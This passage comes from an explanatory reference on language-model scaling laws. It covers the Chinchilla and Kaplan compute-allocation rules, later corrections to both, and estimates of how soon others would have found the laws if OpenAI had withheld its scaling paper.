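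DeepMind then tested the result at a large scale. It had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%. Chinchilla also takes much less compute to run because it is a quarter of Gopher's size. This is only one comparison, at a compute budget almost 200 times larger than any in the second method, but the smaller model did better, as the fits had predicted.

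The third method contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the runs' errors instead of adding them up. The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the fit corrected, the exponent is 0.51 and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

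Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts DeepMind reported differ by up to 15% from the counts implied by its own descriptions of the models. The best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter whichever count they used.

### Why the 2020 rule favoured size too much

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule had skewed its results. In nearly every run, Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over 131 billion tokens, and they used the loss at earlier points to estimate how shorter runs would have done. In a run designed to be short, the learning rate would have fallen sooner and the loss would have ended lower, so OpenAI's method overstated the loss of short runs.

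That is true, but it turns out to explain little of the difference. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result on two collections of web text and then removed the suspected causes one at a time, in more than 900 training runs:

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
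| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model size instead, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer and the embedding tables out of their parameter counts, which matters much more for small models than for large ones. A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters by their count, and its last layer, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has another 6.4 million. In a 48-layer network with a width of 1,600, the last layer adds only 5%. The large network is about 3,700 times the size of the small one by their count, but about 230 times when the last layer is included. Leaving it out therefore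 exaggerates how fast the best model size grows with compute.

Warmup is the period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. By DeepMind's rule, a model with ten million parameters should train on about 200 million tokens, which is about an eighth of that warmup. Small models therefore needed extra text to get through the warmup. This mattered less for larger models, so the amount of text needed seemed to rise very slowly with model size.

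The fixed batch size caused a similar problem. At 524,288 tokens per step, the same small model gets through its 200 million tokens in fewer than 400 steps, too few to learn well. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and used their 2018 work on batch sizes to correct for it, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and optimizer but kept OpenAI's warmup and way of counting, they got 0.72. So most of the error left in the published rule comes from the last layer and the warmup.

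*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. It starts from DeepMind's fitted formula, removes the embedding parameters, restricts the models to OpenAI's range of sizes, and calculates an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters gave an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not. Porian and colleagues' step-by-step account seems more complete, since their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute and tested the warmup separately. But both studies found that the counting method caused a large part of the discrepancy.

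Schaeffer and colleagues reached a compatible result by deliberately corrupting DeepMind's parameter counts. When they multiplied every count by the same number, the best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted but stayed constant as compute grew. When they subtracted about 40 million parameters from every model, the fitted α fell to 0.20, which gives an allocation exponent of about 0.65 with the corrected β of 0.37. Leaving out the last layer distorts the counts in much the same way, because it removes a large share of a small model's parameters and almost none of a large model's.

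Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula can be used to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted. Gundlach and colleagues restate OpenAI's rule in raw operations, and at GPT-3's compute budget their version gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI made GPT-3 much smaller than that. The corrected formula implies that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute, and the 510-billion-parameter model's loss with less than a fifth. These figures assume that the formula, which describes loss on DeepMind's text, also holds for OpenAI's.

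Even DeepMind's rule may not be final. Videau and colleagues found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. DeepMind's formula cannot represent this because it adds separate terms for model size and data. Videau and colleagues' formula fits the measurements more closely, and at the largest budgets the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by up to a factor of 100. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether DeepMind's result holds despite errors in the parameter counts, but they kept DeepMind's formula, so the two findings do not conflict.

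### Whether another group would have found the better rule first

None of OpenAI's mistakes was inevitable, and earlier work pointed to a more even split of compute between model size and data. Baidu's fits, Komatsuzaki's rule and the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted to their largest text dataset imply that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.57. All of these exponents are closer to the modern value than OpenAI's 0.73.

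The mistakes also shrink as models grow. Porian and colleagues note that, in a large enough model, the last layer is negligible, any fixed warmup is short, and the exact settings matter less. Most of DeepMind's models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. Google or Nvidia might have avoided the problem by starting with larger models, since both were already training models with billions of parameters in 2019.

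On the other hand, any group trying to save compute would have been tempted to do as OpenAI did and use a single long run with one learning-rate schedule, which supplies a loss for every shorter training length. Using a separate schedule for each length roughly doubled the compute needed for Porian and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI also left the embeddings out of its count of model size, which made the law in model size very clean but contributed to the error in the allocation rule. Another group looking for a clean law could easily have done the same. OpenAI's follow-up of October 2020, on images, video and other data, kept the same warmup and the same way of counting, and its exponent was again near 0.73.

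A laboratory could also have missed the rule by training all its models with the same ratio of data to parameters. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, and researchers cannot tell from the results which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested this by fitting formulas to runs with a single ratio and predicting the loss at other ratios. On average, OpenAI's joint formula explained 50% of the variation and DeepMind's explained 78%. OpenAI's did worse partly because the fitting program sometimes got stuck at its starting values. Training every size on the same number of tokens, as Nvidia did with Megatron-LM, has a similar drawback, since it shows the effect of size but not of data.

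DeepMind's study depended on OpenAI's. Hoffmann and colleagues took from it the question of how to divide a compute budget, the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the assumption that the best model size follows a power law in compute. They presented their result as a correction of Kaplan and colleagues. Gopher, the model they set out to improve on, was trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3, which was trained on so few because of the 2020 rule. Without that rule, laboratories might not have built models so large relative to their training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues would have had less to correct.

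But DeepMind's measurements did not depend on OpenAI's. The second method requires only a list of compute budgets and a range of model sizes for each, and someone who had never heard of a scaling law could have designed it. DeepMind also had a practical reason to make these measurements. Gopher used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, and as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, a laboratory can usually train a model of that size only once, so it needs to choose the size well beforehand. Any laboratory planning a run that large would have faced the same choice, whether or not OpenAI had published. It would also have needed a lot of compute to find the best size. If DeepMind trained eight models at the highest of its nine budgets, those eight alone took about 280 petaflop/s-days, roughly as much as the upper estimate for OpenAI's entire study.

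## How soon the findings would have come without OpenAI's paper

DeepMind could have made its 2022 measurements without reading OpenAI's paper, but we can't infer from this when DeepMind or anyone else would have made them. Published estimates of the delay range from a few months to several years. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some estimates are for when another group would have fitted the curves and others are for when other companies would have believed in scale enough to pay for it.

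### The case for a delay of months

By January 2020, most parts of the finding had been published, language models were growing fast independently of OpenAI's paper, and several companies could easily have afforded to repeat the study.

In online discussions of GPT-3 in 2020, some people argued that a company needs no theory of intelligence to train bigger models. A bigger model would beat the last published result, and a few million dollars is a small sum for a company the size of Google. On this view, competitors would have trained larger models with each paper and reached GPT-3's size at most a few years after OpenAI did.

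The most careful published estimate is about GPT-3 and not about the scaling laws. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study for the research organization Rethink Priorities, asked when experts would have expected a model with as much training compute as GPT-3, judging by what they knew just before its release. He averaged three answers:

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
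|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for a model that uses ten times the average | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| Remark by a researcher who had trained large language models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The result depends a good deal on the second row, which has the most weight and was estimated by eye from a graph by Cottier. But its allowance seems reasonable, because models that far above the trend were common, such as Google's Meena in January 2020.

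Cottier also collected testimony that other laboratories were already moving toward larger language models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and that the wait was nerve-racking because a competitor might publish first.

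But all of this is evidence about large models, and the companies that built large models before GPT-3 didn't fit curves to them. The low cost of OpenAI's study could also suggest that others would not have done it soon. If it was already cheap and easy by 2019, something other than money was stopping people, and might have continued to.

### The case for a delay of years

Gwern thought that other labs lacked belief in scaling. He argued in 2020, in his writing around *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea about intelligence. It would build a giant model such as GShard because it expected to use it in Google Translate. He thought DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by working out the brain's functions one module at a time, which might take another decade or two. It would spend freely on a proven design, such as its game-playing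 program AlphaZero, but had no reason to risk everything on one project.

OpenAI had far less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it could not win by the same method. It bet, as a start-up might, that simple networks become capable when they are large enough. Competitors could afford to copy OpenAI, but first they would have to accept that much of their own ingenious work mattered less than size. Gwern therefore thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophies after GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'."

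That forecast failed quickly. In late August 2020, 86 days after OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, Gwern pointed out that, as far as he knew, nobody had announced a comparable new model even as large as Turing-NLG, which is about a tenth the size of GPT-3. Within about three months, DeepMind had started training Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3. The training took 920 hours in November and December, and outsiders didn't hear of it for another year. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* therefore counts only seven months between GPT-3's publication and the completion of a better model.

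Gopher doesn't refute Gwern's view of what would have happened without GPT-3, since DeepMind had GPT-3 as an example. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work on large language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He says he is very uncertain, and he couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity was responsible. If the true figure is in that range, disbelief at those two companies would have delayed their work by at most a year and a half without GPT-3.

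The history of AlexNet is some evidence for a longer delay. Companies could have paid for an image classifier like it years before 2012, but nobody built one until the hardware cost only about $1,000 and a few enthusiasts could try it themselves. When hardly anyone believes in an idea, nobody may test it until testing it is cheap. A model like GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, so the wait for one could have been long.

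The scaling curves cost much less to measure than GPT-3 cost to train, and even a university could have measured some of them. So a few enthusiasts could have found the curves while their managers still thought GPT-3 was a waste of money. Disbelief would therefore have delayed a second GPT-3 more than it delayed a second set of curves.

### A secret worth keeping

Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about the risks of advanced AI, started from the same premise and argued that publishing impressive results is reckless. They reasoned that if few people believe scale leads to powerful AI, the belief is effectively a secret even though the evidence is in print, and that anything that persuades more people brings a dangerous race closer.

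One version of this argument says the secret lasted until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and convinced the AI researchers at Meta. By then the formulas had been public for almost three years, and Meta's researchers could have read them at any time, which suggests that OpenAI's paper didn't reveal much. The same writer thought that less formal versions of the scaling laws were well known before 2019. If both claims are right, withholding the paper would have protected very little, and OpenAI would have had to withhold its models to keep the secret.

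Other people in these discussions doubted that secrecy would help. They argued that if laboratories spend as much as they can on compute now, AI will improve in steps that everyone can see, whereas a long pause could lead to a sudden jump once somebody noticed what was possible. They conceded that this reasoning fails if the early spending produces human-level AI before progress becomes smoother.

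*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a later post on the same forum, imagines a history without the early conversations about AI safety that influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. It argues that those companies did more than speed up progress. Without them, Microsoft or Facebook might have led the field, and neither had a special reason to concentrate on language models. The post is a fair warning against assuming that everyone else would have gone in the same direction without OpenAI's whole scaling program, but it has little bearing on a history in which OpenAI exists and keeps one paper private.

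### Whether the formulas persuaded anyone

If GPT-3 alone persuaded people that scaling worked, the date of the paper would hardly matter. Gwern's account is useful evidence because he had read the scaling papers and followed the subject more closely than almost anyone. He wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that despite the papers, results from models such as Meena, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG had made him suspect that the curves were starting to bend. He thought further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters, until GPT-3 changed his mind.

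People were slow to be persuaded even by GPT-3. OpenAI posted the paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post, and many readers scoffed at the cost of training such a large model for moderate gains on standard tests. OpenAI then let some people use the model through an online service, and they spent months posting what it wrote. Half a year after the paper was posted, according to Gwern in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, it had won a best-paper award and researchers were rushing to explain that they had seen it coming. Cottier also found that the surge of interest followed the users' demonstrations rather than the paper.

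The scaling curve in the GPT-3 paper impressed people no more in May than OpenAI's earlier curves had in January. So the third view seems right about general opinion. If OpenAI had withheld only the scaling paper, most researchers would still have changed their minds in the second half of 2020.

The formulas did persuade a much smaller group, the people who decide what to train, including those who chose the size of GPT-3. For someone who has to commit millions of dollars to one training run, a fitted line is more useful than a clever poem written by a model. But if OpenAI had kept the paper private, its managers would still have had the line, and GPT-3 would still have been built. The formulas' power to persuade therefore matters most in the case where OpenAI never runs the study.

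### How often somebody else is close behind

Sociologists have asked for more than a century whether discoveries depend on the people who make them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who the inventor is.

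The sociologist Robert Merton went further, writing in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). According to the historian John Hedley Brooke in the *London Review of Books*, Merton thought others would have made those single discoveries too if somebody hadn't made them first. Merton pointed to how anxious scientists are about priority, which would make little sense if nobody were close behind them.

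Stated that broadly, the claim is nearly impossible to disprove, because any discovery with only one discoverer can count as a forestalled multiple. Merton had better evidence in the work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without having seen his. An unpublished OpenAI scaling study would have been in much the same position. Cavendish's case shows that others can rediscover withheld findings, but not how long that usually takes.

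Lists of multiple discoveries can't give one either, just as a list of famous twins can't show how common twins are. A rate requires a count of all discoveries, including those with only one discoverer. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that attempt such a count:

- In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, of whom 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If people are halfway through a project on average, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%.
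- Hill and Stein used a database in which biologists deposit the structures of proteins before publishing them. More than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins.
- Among nearly 3,500 lasting new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 5.6% first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. This probably overstates the rate because some of those papers share an author.
- Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of granted patents.

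Clancy settles on 2% to 3% for academic research. Suppose a project takes a year and its author drops it. If somebody else has a 3% chance of publishing the idea in each later year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54%. At 2%, it is 67%. For an average paper, then, the most likely result of withholding it is that nobody publishes the finding for at least 20 years.

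Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and scientists could mostly tell in advance which proteins would matter. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the probability that it is still undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) studied about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, all of them famous. He found more than one serious attempt or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%).

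These figures leave out much of what matters for a counterfactual. Once someone publishes a finding, the people most able to make it independently read about it and work on something else, so the record looks the same whether a competitor was a month away or nobody else had thought of the question. A participant in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it is hard to verify that a discovery had no near competitor unless people ignored it for a long time afterwards, as they did with Mendel's.

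These lists also leave out failures. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, admitted that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and gave up. He concluded that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Lists also can't include discoveries that nobody has made yet. Potter's list has the same limitation, so it probably makes progress look more inevitable than it is.

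Researchers who are isolated from each other for long periods can miss relevant work. Clancy describes how American and Soviet mathematics grew apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might be able to help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. But those two communities had limited access to all of each other's work. If OpenAI had withheld one paper in 2020, its competitors would still have had nearly all the other research that OpenAI had, including the Transformer and the Baidu study.

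How soon someone else would have found the scaling laws depends largely on whether people could see in advance that they would matter. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance shows only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them. Most researchers in 2019 probably didn't see the importance of a curve of loss against compute, since they had seen Baidu's curves and mostly carried on as before. But it was obviously important to anyone about to spend millions of dollars on a single model. There were few such people in 2019, but their number was growing fast, so the chance of a second discovery must have been rising each year.

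### How a withheld result would have got out

OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the study private for long. The findings would most likely have come out through its own GPT-3 paper, which appeared 126 days after the scaling paper and included a graph of loss against compute. All eight models in the GPT-3 paper were trained on 300 billion tokens, so a reader who had their sizes and losses could also have estimated a scaling law for model size. To keep the curves secret, OpenAI would have had to remove the graph and stop reporting its smaller models' results, which were the paper's main scientific content.

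The practical advice would have spread even without a scaling curve. *Publication decisions for large language models*, another of Cottier's studies, found that developers of models like GPT-3 almost always published the design and training settings, even when they kept the model private. The volunteer group EleutherAI based the settings of its 20-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's because it didn't have the resources to search for better ones. Anyone who copied GPT-3's size and its 300 billion training tokens was following a version of OpenAI's allocation rule, whether or not they had heard of it.

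Researchers also move between companies. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and by OpenAI's account the scaling experiments were complete by about the end of September. Nothing suggests that he passed on any results, and he explained DeepMind's interest in large language models by its plans for safety research. But his move shows that an OpenAI researcher could join a competitor soon after the experiments ended. At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on the scaling laws left OpenAI, and soon afterwards they founded Anthropic. If OpenAI had kept the findings secret, people at two competing companies would have known them from then on. Former employees usually can't publish their old employer's results, but they can run similar experiments again, and they know what to expect.

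Competitors would probably have learned less from rumors. In early 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported that OpenAI was secretly planning a system trained on images, text and other data with massive computational resources. Cottier thinks she was describing DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI announced eleven months later, or early work towards it. Competitors can learn a company's direction from a report like that, but not a scaling exponent, and they could easily dismiss it as hype.

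OpenAI's researchers would also have wanted the credit. Merton observed that scientists are often secretive early in a project and then rush to publish to show they were first. After Rosenfeld and colleagues published a similar formula in September 2019, the longer OpenAI waited, the more it risked looking like a follower. Cottier's study of publication decisions suggests that openness also helped laboratories recruit, since leading researchers like to work where others can see and check what they do. Competitors would have had the same incentives, so if Google or DeepMind had found the laws in 2020 or 2021, they would probably have published them too, perhaps after a delay.

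### Estimates for each part

The ranges in the table below are this reference's own estimates, measured from January 2020 for the findings and from May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, for belief and action.

| Part | Paper withheld | GPT-3 built without the study | No scaling program at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in data | None | None | None |
| Power law in model size, for small models | None | None | None |
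| Joint formula | None | None | None |
| Law in compute, and the laws for Transformer language models over a wide range | 4 months with GPT-3's graph; otherwise 6 to 24 months, most likely about a year | 6 to 24 months, most likely a little over a year | 1 to 2½ years |
| Allocation rule fitted to experiments | 6 to 26 months | 6 to 26 months | 1 to 3 years |
| Wide belief and action | 0 to 3 months | 0 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years |

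The first three rows need no estimate, because Baidu and then Rosenfeld and colleagues had published those findings by September 2019. Komatsuzaki had also published a rough allocation rule by then, so the table counts only a rule fitted to a proper series of experiments.

An estimate for the compute law can start from three papers from outside OpenAI that came close to it: Komatsuzaki's in June 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues' in September, and the Berkeley study in late February 2020. They came out about four months apart on average, a rate of three a year. None included a fitted compute law. If between a sixth and a third of the papers that followed had included one, over a range wide enough to convince people, the full finding would have arrived at an average rate, r, of 0.5 to 1 a year.

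If publications arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance that nobody has published after t years is e^(−rt). It falls to one half when t = 0.69/r, which is 8 months at the higher rate and 17 months at the lower one. Both rates are far above the 2% to 3% a year for an average paper, and above the 10% that Clancy tries for important ones. At 10% a year, the chance would take between six and seven years to fall to one half. Both rates seem justified because several groups were known to have reached closely related results, and because any version of the law would count, whatever its exponent.

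At the early end of the range, a group that began in early 2020 might have published after six months, since OpenAI's own measurements took eleven months at most and a company with a large cluster could have done the runs in weeks. At the late end, DeepMind had trained six sizes of model by December 2020 and described them in December 2021, 23 months after OpenAI's scaling paper. Anyone who plotted the losses of those six models against compute would have had the curve. The fitted allocation rule would have come by March 2022 at the latest, when DeepMind published its allocation study.

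The most likely date in the second column is slightly later because without the study there would be nothing to leak. The third column adds Cottier's six months because GPT-3 would not have spurred research, and some further time because GPT-2 would not have drawn attention to large language models in 2019.

If OpenAI had run its scaling study but not published the paper, GPT-3 would have appeared on the same day and done just as much to convince people that scaling worked. Competitors might have lost a few months working out how large to make their own models, or might have just copied GPT-3. If OpenAI had never run the study, it might have built a smaller model or waited longer. In the worst case, GPT-3 would have come 11 months later, which is how early Cottier thinks it was.

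Without any scaling program at OpenAI, the first striking model might have been DeepMind's. Cottier's interval of 1 to 18 months would move the end of Gopher's training from December 2020 to between January 2021 and June 2022. DeepMind waited a year before announcing the real Gopher. The public would therefore have heard of it between January 2021, if DeepMind had announced it at once, and June 2023, if it had waited a year again. That is 8 to 37 months after GPT-3's actual publication. The later half of this range is more likely, because DeepMind didn't let the public try Gopher, and public use changed people's minds about GPT-3.

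The least reliable number in these estimates is the share of near misses that would have turned into a compute law. It is a guess about papers that nobody wrote, and people only recognize the three real papers as near misses because they know what OpenAI found. If the share were one in twenty, the halfway point would move to more than four and a half years. Even with that share, if GPT-3 had existed, the delay would be unlikely to exceed about two years, because by then DeepMind had trained its six models and had a practical reason to compare them.
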